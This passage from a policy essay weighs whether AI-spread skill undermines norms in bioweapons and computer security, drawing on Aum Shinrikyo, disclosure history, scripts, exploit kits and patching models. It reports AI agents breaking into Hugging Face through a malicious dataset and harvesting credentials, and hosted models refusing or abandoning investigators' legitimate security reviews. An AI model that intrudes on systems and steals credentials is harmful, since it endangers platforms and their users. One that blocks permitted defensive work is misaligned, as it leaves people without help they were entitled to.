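Hymans also makes the best objection to the book, that success is never clearly defined in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. The leak happened years before the Soviet Union had what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a finished anthrax weapon. Killing many people may therefore be easier than making a weapon an army would accept. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product, and that a weapon needs a tested means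 of delivery. Her point about the word "weapon" is fair, but terrorists don't have to meet an army's standards.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo pursued both biological and chemical weapons with the same leaders and money. By the 1995 subway attack, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled some two dozen properties and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Endo, the virologist Esvelt mentions, ran the biological programme, and another senior member was a doctor.

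Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it thought were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Neighbours once complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Most of its attempts to assassinate people with them failed, but it killed and injured people with sarin several times. The subway attack alone injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

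Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that questioned former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explained the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a chemist with the right training can follow a recipe.

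For biology, this suggests that even advanced training may not carry over to a neighbouring speciality. Endo was a virologist, but the cult was trying to work with bacteria. Aum's experience casts some doubt on Esvelt's figure of 30,000 capable people, most of whom come from fields near virology. It is much weaker evidence about what a virologist could do with a virus. In chemistry, written knowledge took the cult further, so any reassurance there has to come mainly from controls on materials and the difficulty of running a secret plant.

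Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is far harder than many had claimed. Bleek, more cautious, thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty, and that a later group might be less inept. So many things went wrong that nobody can say which was decisive.

Some of the cult's problems came from outside. It avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes, presumably because it feared leaving a trail. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police apparently knew nothing about.

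Professional norms seem to have done very little to restrain the group. Bleek finds that moral inhibitions hardly slowed the inner circle, whose members had moved by stages from hiding an accidental death to murder and then to mass attacks. Each crime made it harder for them to leave. Many ordinary members who staffed the production sites probably didn't know what they were helping to make.

### The dispute over de-skilling

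Vogel uses "deskilling" for the claim that technology is removing the need for complex skills in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in a 2026 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* that people have made this claim since the 1980s, most recently about DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She thinks it has been wrong each time for much the same reasons.

She argues that an AI's instructions only add to explicit knowledge. They may contain serious errors that a beginner can't recognise, and even correct instructions need adapting to the local water, equipment and ingredients. An expert can make better use of the advice but still has to test it in the lab. She also objects that most assessments stop once someone has a dangerous microbe. A weapon-maker would still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it. These steps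 need different skills and give the project more chances to fail.

Her last objection is strongest for agents such as anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. It is weaker for a virus that spreads on its own and causes a pandemic, which is the case that worries Esvelt and Amodei most. The record of false alarms is also less reassuring than it seems, because the polymerase chain reaction did become routine. And unlike a written protocol, an AI can discuss a failed attempt with the person who made it. Researchers have begun laboratory trials to measure whether that helps beginners.

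Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours stronger export controls, partly because they force a covert programme to buy ill-matched equipment from many sources and then work out how to combine it. She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stocks. She thinks any rules for AI should wait for evidence of what scientists can do with it.

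### Norms as one layer among several

The laboratory practitioners Olvera interviewed also see several barriers, including the difficulty of the work and the lack of any good use for the result. Even a government that wanted to release a virus would first have to vaccinate its own people, which is hard to do in secret.

Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Shoko Asahara, Aum's leader, came to suspect after repeated failures that the American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Both accounts appear in the reviews by Eden and colleagues.

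Michael Montague's estimate that 40 to 70 Americans could misuse a viral genome shows how the barriers combine. He began with 400,000 to 700,000 people who have relevant training. He then assumed that 1 in 10 knew how to do the hardest step, that 1 in 10 laboratories had the right equipment, and that 1 person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for the several hundred days the project would take.

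If AI gave all of them the missing knowledge, the number of capable people would rise to between 400 and 700. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of defecting in a given year, as in the earlier illustration, the yearly chance of at least one defection would rise from under 0.1% to between 0.4% and 0.7%. A tenfold increase in the risk of a pandemic would be very bad, but the yearly chance would still be far below the 39% for 50,000 capable people. Similarly, if weaker norms made virologists several times more likely to defect, the lack of equipment and privacy would still stop most of those who tried.

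This works only if the barriers are separate, and they partly overlap. Montague reduces his estimate most for the difficulty of getting unsupervised access, which depends on colleagues paying attention. He and Matt Sharkey, the other specialist who made an estimate, disagreed about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Much of upholding a professional norm is noticing such things and speaking up, so if the norm decayed, the access barrier would probably weaken too. Olvera adds that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, which would weaken another barrier at the same time.

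### What an amateur can learn alone

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They think AI developers' safety assessments have relied on the assumption that it is, creating a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who bombed Oslo in 2011. With no scientific training or teacher, he worked alone from material he found online, carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, notes that his own records describe much more than following instructions. He had to choose between methods, cope with practical constraints and repeatedly work out why something had failed. Brent and McKelvey maintain that this work was more complex than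 the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

Brent and McKelvey then break know-how down into smaller abilities and ask which of them a language model can put into words. They tested three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the recovery of live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. Poliovirus is also Vogel's example of an experiment that people couldn't repeat from the written protocol. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, while Vogel described what people managed to do at the bench.

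Breivik's case counts against the claim that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. A failed attempt is a sign that something is wrong, and a patient person can keep trying. The case is weaker evidence about biology, because Breivik was doing chemistry, where Danzig thinks a recipe helps much more. His manifesto also recommended anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he ever obtained any, and he attacked with a bomb and guns, which is roughly what Olvera's practitioners would have predicted.

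Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In the RAND paper, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some know-how into words, especially when they work side by side, but she thinks a definition based on that leaves out unconscious skill and what a team knows collectively. Brent and McKelvey don't need to show that AI can convey all of this knowledge, because a lone attacker who wants to repeat one published result may not need the communal knowledge of a Soviet factory. Their argument is therefore most worrying for small projects that copy earlier work, while Ouagrham-Gormley's holds up better for large programmes and for anything new.

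Neither side's argument transfers well to software. There is hardly any physical work to learn, though experienced security researchers have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of where in a program mistakes are likely. A test usually shows within seconds whether an exploit works, so a beginner can correct mistakes quickly. Nobody has to grow anything, order ingredients or run a secret facility. If an AI can find the flaw and write the exploit, its user doesn't need to learn the skill.

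## The case that wider skill helps defenders and norms can be rewritten

Several writers, most of them from computer security, expect AI to strengthen defenders as well as attackers, because the people who maintain software may also get help from it. They also doubt that a profession's rules must fail when conditions change, because security researchers have already rewritten theirs.

### Why researchers began to publish flaws

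This argument predates computers. In 1853 the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs rejected the idea that discussing weak locks would teach people to steal. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," he wrote, and they already knew more than honest people could teach them. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* contrasts Hobbs's view with a 1953 manual on opening safes, which advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it. Blaze had a stake in the matter, since locksmiths had objected when he published a weakness in master-key systems.

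Software companies and researchers began with secrecy too. In its early years, CERT/CC published a flaw only once a fix existed. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recalls that vendors then had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Frustrated researchers started posting complete details on public mailing lists, a practice called full disclosure. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier gives an economic reason this worked. A flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, and publicity makes that problem worse.

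Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice of publishing flaws "information anarchy" and pointed to several worms built using published research. Schneier accepted that criminals read the mailing lists. But attackers had sometimes known about a flaw for months or years before the vendor did, so silence protected users less than it seemed to. He proposed judging each policy by its "window of exposure", which is the area under a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low, while publication raises it in the hope of ending it sooner. Publication therefore reduces total exposure only if a fix follows quickly and people install it.

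Coordinated disclosure grew out of this fight. Schneier thinks that private reporting works because the threat of publication is almost as effective as publication, and that it will stop working if the threat goes away. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) likewise attributes its success to the threat and to the effect publication would have on the vendor's customers. Neither gives before-and-after numbers, but vendors' record of meeting Project Zero's deadline fits their explanation.

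Security researchers have changed their norm twice, from private reporting without a deadline to immediate publication, and then to private reporting with a deadline. The deadline doesn't rely on strangers holding back, so if AI lets more people find flaws, researchers can shorten it, as Project Zero plans to do. AI threatens the embargo more, because an embargo fails once someone else finds the same flaw.

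Schneier set limits on disclosure in 2001. He opposed handing out easy-to-use exploits, because software lets people carry out attacks they don't understand. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. AI makes describing a flaw more like handing out an exploit, because a model may be able to write the exploit from the description. In the October 2025 essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warn that defenders can no longer assume that they will have time to patch or that withholding details will stop an attack.

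They also describe how defenders might adapt. Developers could have AI find and repair flaws before a program ships, and customers might eventually patch a vendor's product without waiting for the vendor. That would require new rules about who is liable when a customer's patch breaks something. The three authors call all of this speculation.

### Open models and the Hugging Face break-in

The current version of the argument concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer. His main example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

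Autonomous AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models hosted by their developers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and the logs and credentials never left the company.

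Ng's own team had a similar experience, which he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. The team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that Ng had just released with a colleague. They tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped partway and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. They finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

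Both cases show that refusals can slow defenders down, but they are weak evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. Ng doesn't report any flaw that the open models found. At Hugging Face the attacking models came from OpenAI, so we learn little from the episode about what criminals do with open ones. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a suitable model tested and ready before they need it. Developers could also try to solve the problem by restricting vetted defenders less. Ng agrees that models should refuse some requests, such as requests for detailed directions for harming people.

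### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations are slow to adopt it. They admit that this is no reason to worry less about misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They place their hope in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

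Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long tested software on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan say defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer typically reports a crash, and someone with skill still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. An AI agent may do that work too, which would lower the skill an attacker needs further than fuzzers did.

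Kapoor and Narayanan consider limits on AI models brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that concentrating on restrictions may draw money and political attention away from better infrastructure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They also criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and who insist that technology fit around them. They value institutions as a source of stability but think these institutions need serious reform.

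Someone has to build resilience, though. Kapoor and Narayanan want help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which they expect to be at real risk. They acknowledge that the US government has provided little of this help so far.

### Fixes have to keep up

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, works out when faster discovery stops helping. In a simplified version of the model, a company's software has U undiscovered flaws, and people normally find a share λ of them each month. AI multiplies that rate by k, and a share θ of the findings need fixing, so the company has θkλU new flaws to fix each month. If it can fix μ flaws a month, its backlog grows whenever θkλU exceeds μ.

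Suppose there are 1,000 hidden flaws, people find 2% of them a month, and half of those found need fixing. That makes ten repairs a month. A team that can manage 30 could keep up if discovery became three times as fast. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the team would face 100 repairs in the first month and fall behind.

The outcome depends on whether the flaws run out. If developers add no new ones, the team has only 500 repairs to make and finishes in about 17 months. The software is then much safer, but attackers with the same AI have had more than a year to exploit the unfixed flaws. If developers add 80 flaws a month and half need fixing, the team gets 40 new repairs a month in the long run and never catches up. The AI's speed no longer matters at that point, because nobody can keep finding flaws faster than developers create them.

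Models published in 2022 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly imply that faster testing helps defenders if it leaves no more flaws to find, perhaps before the software is released. More creative testing, which keeps finding flaws after simpler methods stop finding them, may hurt defenders more than it helps. CSET also found that writing patches was seldom the main delay. About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch on the day they became public, but users took much longer to install it.

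AI seems to have made writing patches slow again, at least for volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws by 22 May 2026, according to Aspen Digital. Maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. These are early figures, so maintainers may still catch up. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also finds a shortage of people to check reports, write fixes and release them, especially in open source.

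Faster patching may not be enough either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while a flaw stays open, and finds that defenders must both discover and patch flaws faster than the attackers multiply. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both sides, but discovering flaws becomes the defenders' slowest step and the number of attacks grows without limit. Defenders may also be slower to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that critical sectors lack standard ways to check that AI tools are reliable, while attackers can do without such checks.

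### A better ecosystem, after years of harm

Jason Healey thinks the optimists may be right eventually, but he expects "years of hell first". Healey, a Columbia University researcher, has twice worked on cybersecurity in the White House and led an investment bank's response to the computer worms of the early 2000s. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) borrows a former official's image of a "great cleansing forest fire" that burns through old, insecure software. A healthier ecosystem could grow afterwards, with the vulnerabilities found and fixed.

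He reports that five years ago, about ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it. The gap is now three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. These figures measure different things, since the first attack doesn't hit every organisation. Even so, an organisation that takes 243 days to patch now finishes about eight months after the first known attack, whereas five years ago it would have finished about two months before.

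Healey expects AI defences to protect mainly the "security one percent" (those with the money and expertise) and the customers of large AI companies and platforms. Factory equipment, old hospital devices, satellites and home routers mostly fall outside that protection. Other countries might have to depend on American or Chinese companies, whose services can become unavailable for political reasons. The US government had recently forced a brief shutdown of two Anthropic models.

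In Faghani's terms, the better ecosystem also depends on people repairing flaws faster than developers add them. Healey calls that future speculative.

### Why pathogens are different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on whether attackers would have learned it anyway and could use it, whether defenders can find a solution, and how easily that solution spreads. These factors tend to favor publishing software flaws, because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

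Some viruses have no vaccine, and HIV still had none when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Where a vaccine is possible, people must develop, test and manufacture it, then persuade others to take it. Knowledge about attacking may also be useless for defence. They point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They warn against applying security researchers' disclosure rules to fields where fixes are harder, but accept that publication may be worthwhile when scientists can develop a treatment reasonably soon.

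They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from publication because they can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. AI probably brings less skilled people into that zone. The same AI can help write a software patch. It may also help scientists design a vaccine, but it can't deliver that vaccine overnight to everyone who needs it.

Kapoor and Narayanan extend their argument to biology, but with different defences. They want companies to screen DNA orders, governments to track dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps. These defences work by stopping an attacker before there is a pathogen to release, and they rely on the barriers of materials, equipment and tacit knowledge that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasise. If those barriers are weaker than thought, Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurance about biology is weaker too. The human body also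 seems to fall under Schneier's old exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix.

### Where the three views part

The first disagreement is about what happened when hacking tools, chemical knowledge and DNA synthesis reached more people. If scarce skill had kept people safe, harm should have risen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that each advance gave outsiders less ability than people feared. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a burst of harm followed by better defences, roughly as they describe the early internet.

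People also disagree about how much skill AI supplies. Amodei fears that it could take a disturbed loner most of the way to an expert's ability. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it mainly adds to the written information people can already get. Ng accepts that AI agents help attackers find flaws faster, so he wants defenders to have them too. Trials that compare beginners with and without AI can test the claims about laboratory work, though a trial of one task can't measure how much AI would help with a whole weapons project.

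Limiting access makes sense if dangerous capabilities stay in a few companies' hands for long enough to matter. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to stay there for months at most. A few months could still help a maintainer fix a list of flaws, but would do little for someone who needs a vaccine that doesn't exist.

The remaining question is whether other controls can replace professional restraint. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls and inspections, and Kapoor and Narayanan favour screening and better defences, so these writers agree more here than elsewhere. The dispute is over how effective the controls have to be. A measure that stops nine attacks in ten would be a great success against computer crime but might not be enough against a pathogen that could kill millions after one release.

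## What happened when hacking tools reached amateurs

Since the 1990s, amateurs have been breaking into computers with tools written by experts, so security offers the longest record for comparing the three views. If the disclosure norm had depended on scarce skill, it should have weakened as the tools spread.

### From scanners to rented attacks

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked computers across the internet for known weaknesses. Farmer had earlier written COPS, which *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) calls a very early vulnerability scanner, perhaps the earliest. On the day SATAN came out, The Independent reported that an industry newspaper had likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". CERT/CC had already examined a test version and issued an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks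 (SATAN)* (1995).

One subscriber to the Bugtraq mailing list didn't understand the "mass hysteria", writing that attackers had their own tools and that programs open to the same abuse had been online long before. The blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* (flyingpenguin) relays a similar point, that SATAN automated what CERT/CC had already made public.

SATAN could show which computers looked weak, but breaking into them still took some skill. Scripts removed the need for that skill by carrying out known attacks automatically. Experts called people who ran scripts without understanding how they worked "script kiddies". In 2003 H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework that collected exploits behind one set of commands, so that a user could pick an exploit and aim it at a target. Professional testers use it to check their clients' systems, but attackers can use it too.

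From about 2006 criminals also sold and rented exploit kits, which tried to exploit a series of mostly known flaws in the browser of anyone who visited a booby-trapped website. Customers needed money and a supply of visitors but hardly any knowledge, though somebody skilled still had to keep the kit up to date. Blackhole, a leading kit, soon fell out of use after Russian police arrested its author in 2013, but rivals took its place.

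### What a script changed

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) traced what happened to three flaws once attackers had scripts for them. They chose the three with the most incidents in CERT/CC's records from 1996 to 1999. They read each incident's summary and counted the incident only if the evidence clearly showed that someone had used that flaw to break in.

One of the flaws was in phf, a directory program that came with two popular web servers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and advisories explaining how to fix it followed within weeks. An attacker could easily use the flaw by hand, but reported intrusions stayed rare until after a script appeared in June. They rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. The script only copied the server's password file, although the flaw gave an attacker much more control. Most reported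 intruders took only that file, which suggests they were running a program they didn't understand.

The other two cases, in widely used mail and domain name software, followed much the same pattern. In all three, a fix was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off mass intrusions. They accept that disclosure may have contributed, since a script can appear only after it. Their sample is small and consists of the worst cases, so it can't show how often a script appeared and few intrusions followed.

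Arbaugh and others then fitted a single curve to the three cases, according to the University of Maryland's *Vulnerability Research*. The curve is C = I + S√M, where C is the number of incidents so far, M is the time since attacks began, and I and S are constants. On this curve, new incidents become less frequent but never completely stop. If I is zero, a flaw that had caused 50 incidents after one month would reach 100 after four months and 150 after nine.

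Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, offer a model that helps to explain both the effect of a script and the long tail. An attacker can launch κ attacks at random. A share n of computers have the flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those have patched it. Each success is worth ρ, each attempt costs c, and getting a working exploit costs C₀. Attacking pays only if

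C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c]

Suppose κ is 1,000, one computer in five has the flaw, a success is worth $5 and an attempt costs 10 cents. Before anyone patches, the right-hand side is $900. Someone who would need $2,000 worth of work to write the exploit won't attack, but will if a script is free. With a free script, attacking still pays when 80% of owners have patched and stops paying only at 90%. Many intruders in the 1990s wanted bragging rights more than money, but the same reasoning applies to them. This may be why people were still attacking phf more than two years after the fix.

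### The rules came later

Most of what researchers now call coordinated disclosure is younger than the first of these tools.

| Period | Tools | Rules and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1994 | COPS | CERT/CC (1988); Bugtraq (1993) |
| 1995–1999 | SATAN (1995); scripts for known flaws | Argument over full disclosure |
| 2000–2004 | Metasploit (2003) | CERT/CC's deadline (2000); draft standard for "responsible" disclosure (2002) |
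| 2005–2020 | Exploit kits | Wider use of bug bounties; ISO standard and Project Zero (2014); guidelines for flaws affecting several vendors (2017) |

People argued about amateurs throughout the dispute over the new rules. At a conference in July 2000, Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, complained that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", as ZDNet reported in *CERT to disclose software flaws*. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a campaign called Anti-Security wanted researchers to stop publishing new flaws and exploits, and accused security companies of profiting from fear.

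In 2000 CERT/CC stopped waiting for vendors and said it would publish a flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix existed. It explained that people were already publishing flaws, often with working exploits, before vendors had had a fair chance to fix them. Withholding flaws would therefore no longer have kept much secret.

In 2002 the researchers Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopt a standard for "responsible" disclosure. They withdrew the proposal after critics objected that the task force was the wrong body to decide this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a disclosure standard in 2014. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, published guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors in 2017, according to the University of Fribourg's *Coordinated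 vulnerability disclosure*, an archive of documents from these debates.

This order of events doesn't fit well with the simple idea that easy tools wear a norm away, but it doesn't prove that the norm was healthy. Ellickson's whalers went to court more often as their community became less close-knit, and security researchers may have written down their rules for a similar reason. flyingpenguin notes that people traded flaws in secret for years before CERT/CC existed, so there was no golden age to decline from. foo.be's *Acknowledging Reality in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) also rejects the idea of steady progress towards coordination and points out that some researchers still practise full disclosure. Each change in the norm was a change in what most researchers approved of, and some always acted differently.

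### The worm years

The most visible harm came from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Healey lists ten that caused widespread disruption, including Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser. In January 2003, SQL Slammer infected essentially every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes. It did its damage by flooding networks with traffic, although it carried no destructive code. The investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to patch its systems, and lost millions of dollars.

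Healey cites Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004 (over $40 billion a year), in 2025 dollars. This figure doesn't measure the cost of giving tools to amateurs. A worm needs one competent author and then spreads on its own, so the losses depended less on how many people could write one than on how many computers had the same flaw.

Amateurs could still draw the attention of the White House, which held its first summit on cybersecurity after a teenager attacked Amazon, eBay and Yahoo. Healey recalls that intruders then had no easy way to make money from hacking, so many of them hacked for amusement or to impress one another. Criminals and intelligence agencies became much more active in the mid-2000s.

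Nimda, Code Red, Slammer and the other worms that Healey dealt with at the bank all exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's software. Companies and policymakers pressed Microsoft to change, and in early 2002 it stopped developing new Windows features for two months. During that time, security engineers taught some 8,500 employees to design secure software, according to a book by Scott Shapiro that Healey quotes. Healey thinks Microsoft's changes made the whole internet less vulnerable, but the benefit took time. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser were still able to spread after the halt because customers were running software that Microsoft had written before it.

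### Counting attacks around disclosure

The worms show that insecure software did harm, but not whether the disclosure norm reduced that harm. To find out how publication affects attacks, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They searched nine roughly week-long samples of traffic, collected between November 2002 and December 2003, for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. They compared how attacks changed for secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and patched flaws.

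By this comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw added 0.25, though the data are also consistent with no effect. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there wasn't. Attackers apparently studied patches to learn how the flaws worked.

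These estimates are shaky. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. The figure of 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons between one period and the next, and the first three account for all of it, while the other five average roughly zero. Another statistical model in the same paper estimates slightly more attacks on patched flaws than on published ones without a patch. Honeypots can't show how many attacks succeeded against real users, but they recorded attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published, which supports Schneier's point that keeping a flaw quiet doesn't stop every attacker from learning about it.

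Arora and colleagues also cite research on how vendors react to disclosure. A 2005 study by Arora and three other researchers found that vendors released patches sooner after early disclosure, and faster when CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. A separate study found that software companies lost market value when their flaws became public. Both results fit Schneier's explanation of why the threat of publication works, although people may also be more willing to publish flaws that are easy to fix. Faster patches also don't necessarily make products safer. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws hadn't made software much better, so the benefits of disclosure didn't outweigh its drawbacks.

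Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, had far more data. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec and could see which programs had appeared on 11 million customers' computers since 2008. They looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public, by taking malicious files that exploited known flaws and checking whether copies had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 flaws exploited in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months.

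After disclosure, attacks on these flaws rose 2- to 100,000-fold. That range overstates the effect of disclosure, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files beforehand and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus software became much better at recognising an attack once the flaw was public. They also studied only flaws that criminals had already found, and their method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts knew about. Still, better detection seems unlikely to explain all of a 100,000-fold increase. For 42% of all the disclosed flaws that attackers went on to use, exploits appeared within 30 days.

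Unlike the previous two studies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, which is the choice the norm governs. It finds that attacks spread faster after full disclosure and reach more of the potential targets. According to a summary by Temple University, the total number of attacks is about the same, but more of them come early. So coordinated disclosure may have done more to delay attacks than to prevent them. A delay is useful if people patch their systems in that time, but the administrators in Arbaugh's cases often didn't.

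### Finding new flaws stayed hard

Script kiddies, who could only run published exploits, had no new flaws to leak or report, so they couldn't break an embargo. The disclosure norm only needed to restrain people who found new flaws. As long as that group remained fairly small, the number of people exploiting old flaws could grow enormously without making it harder to keep a new one quiet.

The prices of undisclosed flaws suggest that they remained scarce. Bilge and Dumitras cite industry estimates that an undisclosed flaw could sell for $5,000 to $250,000 around 2012. Buyers would not pay that much for something an amateur could quickly find. The 312-day average also suggests that defenders seldom found the flaws attackers were using, although some people may have found them and said nothing.

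Machines could find flaws too, but only with expert help. In the mid-2010s, Mayhem, the program that won an automated hacking contest run by a US defence research agency, found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of Linux, about 250 of them new. Healey notes that this took a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer. According to Schneier on Security, a tool called IDA Pro let many more people do reverse engineering, the laborious job of working out how a program functions without its source code. Its users still had to understand what they were looking at, so tools like this probably increased the number of people who could find flaws without making it possible for everyone.

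Money, as well as scarcity, kept the norm going, because vendors and security companies started paying people to report flaws. The payments could motivate even a hobbyist who didn't care what other researchers thought. Google offered up to $60,000 for attacks on difficult targets such as its Chrome browser, and security companies paid up to $10,000 for exploits so that they could build protection against them. Between 2000 and 2007, researchers disclosed about 10% of vulnerabilities through programmes run by two such companies.

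Secret buyers often paid more. Some paid in instalments that stopped once a patch came out, so the seller had a reason to hope nobody else would report the flaw. Rich (2014) observed in *Research Revisited* that many flaws never reached the public, because researchers could support whole companies by selling them to governments and other bidders. Fear of prosecution kept other researchers quiet. The published record therefore makes the norm look stronger than it was, since it mostly leaves out people who sold their discoveries or kept them secret.

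### How the three views fare

On the scarce-skill view, harm should have risen as skill spread, and it did. The phf case fits this view especially well. But the norm among researchers didn't collapse, probably in part because new flaws stayed hard to find. Companies could also usually repair the damage from attacks that used known flaws, so thousands of "defections" were expensive but not catastrophic.

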